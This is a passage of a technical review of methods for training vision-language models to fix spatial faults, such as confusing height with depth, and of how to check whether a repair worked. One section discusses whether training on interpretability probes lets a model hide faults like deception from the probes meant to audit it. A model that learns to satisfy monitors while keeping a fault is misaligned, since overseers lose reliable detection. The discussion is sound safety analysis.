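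Subtracting the effect of noise could create part of the correlation. A weak model often has only a slight preference between "left" and "right", so noise reverses many of its answers. Suppose spatial IDs reverse 60% of answers in both a weak and a strong model, while noise reverses 40% in the weak model and 10% in the strong one. If steerability is measured in reversals, subtracting the noise rate gives 20 points for the weak model and 50 for the strong one, even though both respond equally to the IDs. A strong bias towards one word would have a similar effect, because it would keep accuracy near 50% and make the answers hard to change.

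The pattern is less clear within families. In Kang's four-model test, which did not subtract noise, IDs reversed fewer answers in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one, and about the same number in the two LLaVA models. Measuring steerability before and after training with the code loss would be more useful. If accuracy rose and steerability stayed the same, the correlation would be a poor reason for the training.

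### What a flat target leaves out

Kang's target places each object in a 4 by 4 grid with no axis for depth, which matters because LLaVA-1.5 7B already seems to confuse depth with height. When Kang and colleagues steered it with IDs from different heights, the IDs that made "above" more probable also made "front" more probable and "behind" less so. The paper contradicts itself about a second test, which projects the words themselves onto the grid. "Above" falls near "behind" according to the text, but near "front" according to the figure caption. Only the first pairing would fit the rule that farther things appear higher in photographs. Either way, depth has no separate direction among the words tested.

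Training on a flat grid could make this worse. Suppose the code at "dog" has a part of length 1 that points exactly at the correct cell, and a perpendicular part of length 0.5 that marks the dog's distance. The cosine with the target is then $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89, so the loss is 0.11. Removing the distance part would bring the loss to zero, so training would favor discarding the information about how far away the dog is.

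This happens only if distance varies within a batch, because the loss first subtracts the batch average. Kang and colleagues' extraction pictures show objects at four sizes, and apparent size is a cue to distance, but they don't say whether they mixed sizes within a training batch. An easy fix is to compare only the parts of the code along the horizontal and vertical axes. A target with real scene distances, such as Wang and Gao's, goes further. Kang and colleagues report accuracy only on COCO-Spatial, so it is unknown whether their training affected depth.

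A related objection is that the model may not reach its answer mainly through the object-word code. Kang and colleagues allow that spatial IDs may be only one component of a more complex system, and Kelly Cui's group assigns the larger role to the vision encoder. This objection is weaker against Kang's experiment, which computed the loss at the object word but updated the encoder's weights, so any improvement in the visual tokens was available to every later route. The objection would apply more strongly to a version that trained the language model instead.

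### Losing an independent measure

After a model is trained to make its spatial code match the true position, a good match no longer shows that the model had learned to encode position without that training. A correct code with a wrong answer is also no longer evidence that the error arose in the last stage, because the code may be correct only because the loss trained it to be.

The usual reply is to keep another measurement out of training, but the choice of measurement matters. A second probe on the same token at the same layer reads the same vector, so it would probably improve along with the first. A readout from another part of the model, or a patching experiment that measures changes in the model's answer, is more independent.

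The dispute over training on a model's own spatial code is a small case of a wider one in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Many researchers hope to use interpretability tools to audit models for faults that ordinary tests miss, such as deception. Critics of training on these tools argue that such an audit needs a detector that has not been used in training. A developer who trains only on behaviour can still check the internal activations. If the developer also trains on the activations and the warning signs disappear, the fault may be gone or may just be harder to detect.

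Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* defends training on a model's own code. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the question. The essay criticizes the current process, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and start again, with little control over what the model learns from each example. In the essay's example, a model learns arithmetic from text in pirate slang. Goodfire splits the gradient into labelled features to try to keep the arithmetic and discard the slang. Simply deleting the slang directions from the gradient fails because the model finds another way to represent the slang.

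Goodfire accepts that a model trained naively against a probe can learn to satisfy the probe while keeping the fault. It argues that better methods avoid this, and that developers can train with one set of techniques and test with another. In its own work, Goodfire used a hallucination probe to provide the reward for further training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations afterwards. That probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training could presumably influence it only through the text it wrote. This safeguard doesn't apply to a spatial code loss, which is meant to change the activations that the probe reads.

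Others who defend the research point out that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, and that nobody yet knows whether internal measures become unreliable more easily than behavioural ones when used for training. They also argue that training on a fixed probe is safer than refitting the probe throughout training. With a fixed probe, a researcher may be able to fit a new one afterwards, whereas repeated refitting could push the model towards representations that no simple probe can read. Both existing code losses seem to use fixed directions from the original model.

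The spatial case is also milder because the loss rewards what the task requires. The true position of the dog is known, training doesn't reward the model for hiding it, and anyone can test the answers on new photographs. The main risk is that the developer loses a tool for diagnosing the remaining errors. That risk seems acceptable for a large gain in accuracy, but not for a small one that ordinary training could match.

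Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, would approve of the attempt to train on the model's own code, but not of all its controls. They argue that interpretability researchers should judge findings partly by the decisions those findings make possible outside the field. They rate a proposed action on how precisely it is specified (concreteness) and how well experiments support it (validation). Their checklist includes whether a method beats prompting and fine-tuning, holds up across settings and random seeds, and leaves other abilities intact. They note that prompting and fine-tuning often steer language models better than interpretability methods do.

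By these standards, the code losses are concrete but only partly validated. Both beat fine-tuning on the same pictures, and Wang and Gao used four seeds, but Kang and colleagues report no repeated runs or tests of other abilities. Orgad and colleagues also suggest that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects how the model works. A gain from an auxiliary loss is such evidence only if other targets fail to produce the same gain.

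### Other uses for the coordinates

Labels for a code loss take almost no extra work in synthetic scenes, because the program that places the objects also sets their positions. But the same program can also generate an unlimited number of questions. Wang and Gao found that training the model to write out the coordinates did worse than their code loss, but they did not try a much larger and more varied set of questions.

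Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Render to Reason*, give some idea of how well a model can do when fine-tuned on questions alone. They trained the 4-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 on about 394,000 spatial questions, most of them about scans of real rooms. It scored 62.9% on VSI-Bench before they added anything else, while Wang and Gao's 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 scored 42.4% with its code loss. The comparison is unfair to Wang and Gao, who used an older model, 2,988 questions about coloured blocks and an hour of training. Still, the 20-point difference makes the code loss's 6-point gain look less important, unless the loss also helps a model already trained on hundreds of thousands of questions.

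### Learning from another model's features

A developer can also skip the coordinates and train the visual tokens to resemble the features of another vision model. Yoon and colleagues do this at layer 16 of the 32 in LLaVA-1.5, with the loss

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\bigl(P(e_i),\, y_i\bigr).$$

Here $e_i$ is the visual token for patch $i$ at that layer, $y_i$ is the vector for the same patch from the other model (the teacher), which stays frozen, and $P$ is a small network, trained at the same time, that converts one into the other's format. The method works on ordinary photographs and adds about 3% to the training time.

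Their comparison of teachers includes LLaVA's own CLIP encoder. The scores below come from three tests: What'sUp, the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench (counting and relative position), and MMVP, which targets cases that CLIP represents badly.

| Teacher | What'sUp | CV-Bench, 2D | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 56.8% | 28.2% |
| CLIP, the model's own encoder | 44.5% | 59.5% | 29.3% |
| DINOv2 | 48.6% | 59.7% | 33.3% |
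| Segment Anything | 49.8% | 57.6% | 30.3% |
| Depth Anything v2 | 47.3% | 58.6% | 28.7% |

Using the model's own encoder as the training target gave about half the gain of DINOv2 on What'sUp and nearly all of it on CV-Bench. So a model can improve by retaining information it already had, which supports the general idea behind a code loss. On MMVP, the model's own encoder helped little, presumably because it passes on its own blind spots. Kang's target has the same limit, since it also comes from the model. These results are the closest thing to a direct comparison of internal and external targets, but the internal target was the encoder's whole output, and position is only part of that.

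The DINOv2 loss also helped with other encoders and language models, with gains of 3.5 to 17.8 points on What'sUp and 1.5 to 3.8 on CV-Bench. Yoon and colleagues shuffled the visual tokens to check that the models had come to rely more on spatial arrangement. Shuffling reduced the original CLIP model's correct answers from 400 to 374 and the aligned model's from 414 to 360. They describe the test set as 788 spatial questions from CV-Bench, but the benchmark's relative-position part has only 650. The set must therefore include other questions, perhaps the ones about counting, so the larger drop is hard to interpret.

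*Spatial Forcing* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of loss to models that control robots. (This is Fuhao Li's group, not the Li group that studied object binding.) The teacher is VGGT, a network that predicts depth, camera positions and 3D points from ordinary images. The method adds a position encoding to VGGT's features and aligns the robot model's visual tokens at layer 24 of 32 with the result. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the average success rate rose from 92.7% to 96.9%. Aligning instead with SigLIP or DINOv2, the two encoders already in the robot model, gave 94.0% and 94.1% respectively.

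Alignment with the model's own encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, raised the average success rate only through the long tasks. On the three groups of shorter tasks, the success rate was 94.8% without alignment, 94.7% with SigLIP and 94.1% with DINOv2, but 97.7% with VGGT, the geometry teacher. Scores on the long tasks were erratic. With VGGT, they were 83.0%, 92.4%, 83.2%, 94.2% and 84.8% when the aligned layer was 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32, respectively. These swings look more like variation between training runs than an effect of layer depth. In a larger training run, the overall success rate also rose less, from 97.1% for the published base model to 98.5%.

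Li and colleagues also froze the trained model and fitted a network to predict depth maps from its visual tokens. Alignment improved the maps from poor to good. This improvement illustrates the problem with trained measures. The alignment loss had trained those tokens to resemble the features of a depth-predicting model, so the success rates are better evidence.

### Predicting a view that the model has not seen

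Wu and colleagues train their models to predict labels for an unseen view, rather than a code or another model's features. They added this task because their models already receive VGGT's geometry features as an extra input, but fine-tuning on questions did little to make the models use them. The model receives five frames of a video and the camera position of a sixth, and fills in a 16 by 16 grid with labels, such as "floor", "wall" or "table", for what would be visible from that position. The loss is the usual error on those labels. A segmentation program produces the correct labels from the real sixth frame, so the task needs no human annotation.

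The results for InternVL3.5 include several useful controls. ReVSI is a corrected benchmark related to VSI-Bench, and 3D-Point-QA is the group's own test of distances and positions at marked points.

| Training | VSI-Bench | ReVSI | 3D-Point-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 62.9% | 44.9% | 55.3% |
| With geometry features | 63.0% | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| With geometry features and new views | 64.6% | 48.0% | 59.9% |
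| With new views, no geometry features | 61.6% | 45.9% | 60.6% |
| With geometry features, predicting colours instead of labels | 62.4% | 45.2% | 60.2% |

The new task added 1.6, 2.2 and 2.9 points over the model with geometry features, and between 1.0 and 2.9 points in Qwen3-VL. Predicting colours instead of labels lowered both general benchmarks slightly, so extra training examples alone don't explain the gain. Wu and colleagues also switched off the geometry features at test time, which hurt the models trained on new views more than the others on all three tests. Neither kind of model had been trained without those features, but the comparison at least addresses whether the answers depend on the information that training was meant to promote. Neither study of code losses includes a similar comparison.

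In an earlier attempt, they trained the model to predict VGGT's features for the unseen view, and accuracy on VSI-Bench fell by 1.5 points. Their explanation is that the model could make this prediction from the geometry features alone, so it never had to combine them with what the objects looked like. Other groups, including Li's in work on robots, have reported gains from predicting geometry features, but their models did not receive those features as input. If the explanation is right, it is also an argument against a code loss, which a model can likewise satisfy without combining the position with anything else.

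None of these three studies compares its method with a loss on the model's own spatial code, and neither study of code losses tests another model's features. Such a comparison might reveal one advantage of the model's own code. Yoon's and Li's methods place a trainable network between the visual tokens and the teacher, and this network can translate the information from whatever form the tokens hold it in. The later layers of the language model receive the tokens without that translation. Kang's loss acts on the activation itself, in a form to which the later layers already respond. A direct test would fine-tune the same model on the same pictures in four runs of equal computing time, one each with Kang's target, the same target shuffled among the cells, DINOv2 features, and extra questions.

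## Checking whether the diagnosed failure went away

Even a well-controlled gain in accuracy doesn't show that training removed the diagnosed fault, because a model can improve on questions it usually got right and stay just as bad on the ones that revealed the fault. Many models, for example, mistake an object's height in the picture for its distance from the camera, and researchers have followed this fault through training in some detail.

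When Kang and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5 7B towards "above", "front" also became more probable. They suggest that the language model has to infer depth from a two-dimensional position. But if the model had learned that higher means farther, "behind" should have become more probable instead. Perhaps LLaVA treats "front" as meaning farther ahead of the camera. This ambiguity may also explain the inverted depth answers that Liao and colleagues found.

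### Why the rule usually works

Min and colleagues derive the rule from the geometry of a camera. Suppose the camera points horizontally at a height $H$ above a flat floor and has a focal length of $f$ pixels. A point on the floor at distance $Z$ then appears

$$y = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

pixels below the horizon. With $H = 1.5$ metres and $f = 1000$, a chair leg 2 metres away touches the floor 750 pixels below the horizon, and one 6 metres away touches it 250 pixels below. The farther chair therefore appears higher.

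The rule fails for objects that don't stand on the floor. If two lamps hang from the same ceiling, the farther one appears lower. Min and colleagues compare the centres of the objects, so a tall cupboard near the camera can also count as higher than a stool behind it.

These exceptions are the counter examples. CV-Bench has only 65 of them among its depth questions, or about 11%, the same share as in EmbSpatial-Bench.

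### Two million spatial examples

Min and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, NVILA-Lite-2B and Molmo-7B, on a mixture of five existing spatial datasets. They used four amounts of data, from 80,000 to 2 million examples. Each cell below gives accuracy on the consistent examples, then on the counter examples. Guessing scores 25% on EmbSpatial's depth questions, which have four objects as answer choices, and 50% on CV-Bench.

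| Training examples | Qwen2.5-VL, EmbSpatial | Qwen2.5-VL, CV-Bench | NVILA, EmbSpatial | NVILA, CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 / 32.6 | 75.5 / 55.4 | 49.0 / 27.1 | 74.4 / 40.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 / 30.2 | 69.7 / 60.0 | 57.7 / 15.5 | 71.6 / 50.8 |
| 400,000 | 52.6 / 27.1 | 65.8 / 58.5 | 61.1 / 34.1 | 81.3 / 58.5 |
| 800,000 | 55.8 / 26.4 | 61.2 / 58.5 | 63.2 / 38.8 | 84.6 / 67.7 |
| 2 million | 60.9 / 24.0 | 62.0 / 53.8 | 60.7 / 41.1 | 97.2 / 93.8 |

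On EmbSpatial, Qwen2.5-VL lost only 11 correct answers out of 129 on the counter examples (95% interval: a loss of 19 points to a gain of 2). But its accuracy fell at every step, and if training had no effect, five values would fall in that order only once in 120 times. The gap between the two groups also grew by 14.8 points (interval: about 3 to 27), so the model probably came to rely more on height.

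On CV-Bench, the same model's gap shrank from 20.1 points to 2.7 after 800,000 examples, but mostly because it did worse on the consistent questions. It got 52 more of those 363 questions wrong and only two more of the 65 counter questions right. A smaller gap therefore doesn't show that the fault went away, since a model that guessed on every question would have no gap.

After training, NVILA answered 61 of CV-Bench's 65 counter examples correctly, up from 26, and it also improved on the consistent examples, which looks like a real repair. On EmbSpatial, however, the gap between its accuracy on consistent and counter examples only shrank from 21.9 points to 19.6. Its accuracy on the counter examples there rose by 14 points, but its accuracy on the consistent ones rose nearly as much.

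The result also depends on the amount of training. On EmbSpatial, the gaps of NVILA and Molmo grew at first but ended slightly smaller than they began. After 80,000 examples, NVILA's gap had nearly doubled to 42.2 points, and a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that spatial training makes the fault much worse. Min and colleagues write in their abstract that the bias intensifies as the data grow, but this describes only Qwen2.5-VL on EmbSpatial.

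The largest run also mixed the five datasets in different proportions, with shares ranging from 9% to 30% instead of the equal fifths used in runs of up to 800,000 examples. The new proportions, as well as the extra data, could therefore have contributed to NVILA's jump on CV-Bench from 67.7% to 93.8%. Min and colleagues report only one run for each amount of data and don't say how many counter examples the mixtures contained.

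EmbSpatial's counter questions may also be hard for reasons unrelated to height. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scores 98.1% and 90.8% on CV-Bench's two groups, but 73.3% and 41.7% on EmbSpatial's. If counter examples more often involve lamps, shelves and half-hidden objects, even a model that didn't use height would score lower on them.

### The tunnel

To remove such differences, Min and colleagues built SpatialTunnel, a set of synthetic pictures that look down a square tunnel. Each picture shows two objects on the tunnel's inner surfaces, always at the same two depths. They moved each object separately through 16 positions around the tunnel, which changes its height in the picture but not its distance. They made 12 renderings of each of the 256 combinations, for a total of 3,072 pictures.

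Each picture comes with four yes–no questions that vary the order of the objects and the words "closer" and "farther". "Yes" is correct for two of them, so a model that always says "yes" scores 50%. Min and colleagues scored the models in two ways. One uses the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and the other uses the answer that it writes. The two methods disagree about what training did to the gap:

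| | Gap by probability, before → after 2 million | Gap by written answer, before → after 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.416 → 0.295 | 0.310 → 0.346 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.033 → 0.127 | 0.091 → 0.043 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.078 → 0.073 | 0.284 → 0.121 |

For Qwen2.5-VL the gap shrank by one method and grew by the other, and for NVILA it was the other way round. The methods can disagree because only one of them takes the model's confidence into account. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55 on every consistent picture and 0.45 on every counter picture has a gap of 0.10 by probability. Its gap by written answers is 1.00, because it writes the right answer every time on the first group and never on the second.

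Accuracy on the counter pictures alone is less ambiguous. For Qwen2.5-VL, it hardly changed, whether measured by probability (0.360 to 0.353) or by written answer (0.342 to 0.335). It stayed well below chance, so the model was still following the rule rather than guessing. For NVILA, it rose from 0.471 to 0.749 by probability and from 0.419 to 0.955 by written answer. NVILA's gap by probability grew only because the model had been guessing at the start and improved even more on the consistent pictures.

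Reasoning before answering can also reduce the error. GPT-5.2 got 55.2% of the counter pictures right in its default setting and 92.2% with reasoning enabled. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on the counter pictures than on the consistent ones. So for models that can reason before they answer, extra reasoning is an obvious baseline for any training method.

An object's size is another cue to its distance, and a second version of the tunnel tests its effect. Min and colleagues made the farther object larger and the nearer one smaller, in steps. Before training, NVILA's accuracy was 0.043 higher when size agreed with distance than when it didn't. After training on 2 million examples, this gap was 0.207. Molmo's gap rose from 0.057 to 0.246. Both models also became more accurate when size was misleading, so they hadn't simply exchanged one mistake for another, but their answers now depended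 more on size.

### Whether the internal code changed too

Min and colleagues repeat an internal measurement at each stage of training, which few studies do. They ask a model about the same picture twice, first "Is A to the left or right of B?" and then with A and B swapped. They subtract the final token's activation in one run from its activation in the other, which removes most of what the two runs share and leaves a difference vector for the relation. They collect these vectors for left, right, above, below, far and close at one chosen layer.

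Two numbers summarise the vectors. Distance coherence is the average cosine between the difference vectors for distance, after reversing the sign of those for "close". It is 1 if every picture gives the same direction and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. The entanglement index compares the average vectors $\mu$ for height with those for distance:

$$\tfrac14\bigl[\cos(\mu_{\text{above}},\mu_{\text{far}})+\cos(\mu_{\text{below}},\mu_{\text{close}})-\cos(\mu_{\text{above}},\mu_{\text{close}})-\cos(\mu_{\text{below}},\mu_{\text{far}})\bigr].$$

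Opposite relations have nearly opposite vectors in these models, so all four terms are about the same size, and the index is close to the cosine between "above" and "far".

The next table lists both numbers alongside accuracy on EmbSpatial's counter examples. Another group built RoboRefer from the same base as NVILA-Lite-2B and trained it on more than 20 million examples, some with depth maps.

| | Distance coherence | Entanglement index | Counter accuracy |
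|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before → after 2 million | 0.043 → 0.052 | 0.457 → 0.472 | 32.6% → 24.0% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, before → after 2 million | 0.052 → 0.104 | 0.539 → 0.550 | 27.1% → 41.1% |
| Molmo-7B, before → after 2 million | 0.075 → 0.112 | 0.279 → 0.474 | 34.9% → 39.5% |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.182 | 0.362 | 59.7% |

Changes in the entanglement index did not match changes in answer quality. In Qwen2.5-VL, the index corresponds to an angle between "above" and "far" of about 63 degrees before training and 62 after, although the model's answers got worse. In Molmo, the index rose by two thirds while the answers improved, and the untrained version has the best index in the table.

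Distance coherence tracked the answers better. It roughly doubled in NVILA, rose by half in Molmo and barely changed in Qwen2.5-VL. When Min and colleagues measured it on the tunnel pictures, it also correlated with counter accuracy on EmbSpatial (0.76) and CV-Bench (0.80). Most of the data points are versions of the same three models, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they would be if the models were independent.

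The index may have failed because of the pictures used to compute it. Suppose a model stores height and distance in two perpendicular directions, with equal strength, and its final token encodes both regardless of the question. On EmbSpatial, the farther object is the higher one in about 88% of the clear cases. The average vector for "far" then contains 0.77 units of height for every unit of distance, and its cosine with "above" is 0.61. That is higher than any value in the table, even though the model's directions for height and distance are perpendicular. Computing the index on equal numbers of consistent and counter examples would avoid the problem.

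### Depth that the model holds but overrides

A model that relies on height may lack better information about depth, or it may have that information and give it too little weight. The two cases would need different training. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, tested eleven models on rendered scenes with two simple objects each. In one set of 500 scenes, the closer object is larger and lower, as usual. In a second set, the closer object is higher, and in a third, it is smaller. In a fourth, neither size nor height predicts distance.

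Qwen3-VL-8B named the closer object correctly in 94.4% of the usual scenes, but in only 42.8% of those where height was misleading and 50.2% of those where size was. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell from 98.6% to 7.4% when height was misleading. Zou and Marttinen also tested SpaceThinker, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fine-tuned for spatial reasoning. It scored 51.8% when height was misleading and 32.4% when size was. The fine-tuning had not removed the fault, though we can't tell from these scores alone whether it had reduced it.

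To see whether the models encoded the correct answer, the researchers averaged the visual tokens of each object, subtracted one average from the other, and trained a linear probe on the difference. They trained it on the scenes in which size and height don't predict distance, so it couldn't rely on either. In the scenes where height misled Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe was right 99.0% of the time.

The rendered scenes contain fog that thickens with distance, so the probe may have been detecting haze. It was less accurate on photographs, which lack this fog, but still picked the closer object in 82.6% of the pairs where height was misleading. When a grey picture replaced the photograph, that fell to 40.3%. The score may have fallen below 50% because the probe still used the tokens where the objects had been, and their position alone would favour the wrong object.

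Zou and Marttinen then strengthened the signal. If the probe's direction is $v$ and its reading for objects A and B is $z$, they add a vector to A's tokens and subtract it from B's:

$$h_A \leftarrow h_A + \alpha\, m\, \operatorname{sign}(z)\, v, \qquad h_B \leftarrow h_B - \alpha\, m\, \operatorname{sign}(z)\, v,$$

where $m$ is the average length of a token's activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The true depth doesn't enter the formula, because the sign comes from the probe. In Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4% when height was misleading and from 50.2% to 90.8% when size was. Random directions had almost no effect. Asking the model in the prompt not to rely on size or height lowered accuracy, and supplying a depth map helped a little with height but not with size.

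These results are good evidence that the later layers can use the depth signal, but the method is a weak fix. Reporting the probe's choice would have scored 99.0% instead of 71.4%. On photographs, the method corrected about 8 of the 144 pairs with misleading height and introduced errors in about 4 of the 305 ordinary pairs. On CV-Bench's depth questions, it lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 93.5%. In the two Gemma 4 models, it lowered accuracy on photographs whether or not the cues were misleading.

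*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* links the competing signal to the vertical part of the vision encoder's position encoding. When Enhao Cui and colleagues mirrored only that part in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 43.9% of the model's answers to CV-Bench depth questions changed, compared with 19.7% when they mirrored the horizontal part. Vertical mirroring changed 51.0% of the answers that had followed the height rule and 17.2% of those that had gone against it. Scrambling the rows at random also moved answers away from the rule, so the experiment shows that the rule needs an intact height code, but not that the model reads a mirrored code backwards. The effect was weaker in the 3-billion-parameter model, and the pattern did not recur on EmbSpatial.

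These experiments suggest that some models receive both height and depth from the picture but give height too much weight. If a probe can already read depth from a model correctly 99% of the time, making depth easier to read would do little to help that model.

Other results suggest that many models can't use depth at all in some pictures. In *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, Liu, Kotseruba and colleagues (2026) showed twelve open and commercial models pictures of several identical objects, one of them at a different depth, and asked whether that one was closer or farther. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 56%, no better than chance. However, the models first had to find the odd object, so their low scores may be partly due to failing to find it.

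### A fault that disappears without a repair

A model can also stop making a mistake by declining to answer. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tests whether models can detect when a picture doesn't allow an answer. In some of its pictures, perspective makes the layout on the image plane differ from the real 3D layout. After LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never followed the image-plane layout in these pictures, but it abstained 86.2% of the time and matched the real layout only 13.8% of the time.

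The fine-tuned model mostly learned to abstain on pictures with the misleading cue rather than to judge depth in them. If the researchers had counted only how often it followed the cue, the repair would have looked nearly complete. Abstaining may well be better than a confident mistake, especially in a robot that can move and look again. In the same study, a second viewpoint helped more than adding depth information to the original picture.

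### How to check a repair

Most of these problems are avoidable with a few decisions before and after training.

1. Choose the test questions before training, by a property of the picture and not by the model's past mistakes. Suppose a model guesses on 200 two-option questions and gets 100 wrong. After training that teaches it nothing, it will still get about 50 of those 100 right, which looks like a 50% repair rate. Counter examples avoid this because the positions of the objects define them. If the past mistakes are the only guide to the fault, one set of questions can serve to find it and a fresh set to test the repair.

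2. Train the model that was diagnosed. The same data made NVILA better on the counter examples and Qwen2.5-VL worse, so a result from one model is a poor guide to another.

3. Repeat the diagnosis after training, with at least one measurement that the training did not optimise. The internal code and the answers both need checking, since in Molmo they moved in opposite directions. For the height fault, researchers could repeat the probe and the write-back of Zou and Marttinen. If the answers improve while the probe stays at 99%, the model has probably learned to give depth more weight.

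4. Report accuracy on the consistent and the counter examples separately, as well as the gap, and record what replaced the wrong answers. The gap alone can't distinguish a model that has learned from one that has started to guess. There also have to be enough questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 45% to 55%, a test needs about 390 counter examples if different questions are used before and after. Asking the same questions twice usually requires fewer. CV-Bench has 65, but a generator like SpatialTunnel can produce thousands.

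5. Compare several training runs with several runs of a matched control. For the height fault, a good control would use the same number of depth questions in the proportions of the two benchmarks, about six to eight consistent ones to each counter example, while the main run used equal numbers of both. Min and colleagues did not make this comparison, so it is unclear whether Qwen2.5-VL got worse because of the skewed examples or because fine-tuning damaged it in general. Single runs can also mislead. NVILA's scores on the relative-depth part of BLINK were 64.5%, 53.2%, 71.8%, 57.3% and 70.2% as the training data grew, on only 124 questions.

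6. Test on other kinds of pictures, and look for losses. NVILA's near-perfect CV-Bench score would have suggested a complete repair if Min and colleagues had not also used EmbSpatial. Related abilities can suffer too: after 2 million spatial examples, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on CV-Bench's questions about relative distance had fallen from 60.2% to 52.2%.

Few training studies meet all six conditions. The table covers the studies that found a spatial fault and then trained a model in response. Neither of the two studies that train on the model's own spatial code measured the diagnosed fault again after training.

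| Study | Failure diagnosed | Model diagnosed | Model trained | Failure measured again? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Wrong positions at the object words | LLaVA-1.5 7B, LLaMA-3.2 11B | Qwen2 2B | No | 91% on COCO-Spatial, 85% for the control |
| Wang and Gao | Colour outweighs position | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, possibly after fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B | No | 5.7 to 7.0 points above plain fine-tuning |
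| *Sophon* | Direction of a change doesn't reach the answer | Four open models | The same four | Yes | Large gains on directions in three models; rotation still at chance in the two tested |
| Min and colleagues | Height taken for distance | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, NVILA-Lite-2B, Molmo-7B | The same three | Yes, in answers and activations | On EmbSpatial's counter examples, better in NVILA and Molmo, worse in Qwen2.5-VL |
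| *Seeing Isn't Knowing* | Flat layout followed when perspective misleads | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The same | Yes | Fault almost gone, but 86.2% abstentions |
| Liao and colleagues | Front–back answers below chance | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The same, with a small trained edit | Yes | 43 points higher |
| Wu and colleagues | Geometry features hardly affect the answers | InternVL3.5, Qwen3-VL | The same | Yes, by switching the features off | 1.0 to 2.9 points higher; answers depend more on the features |
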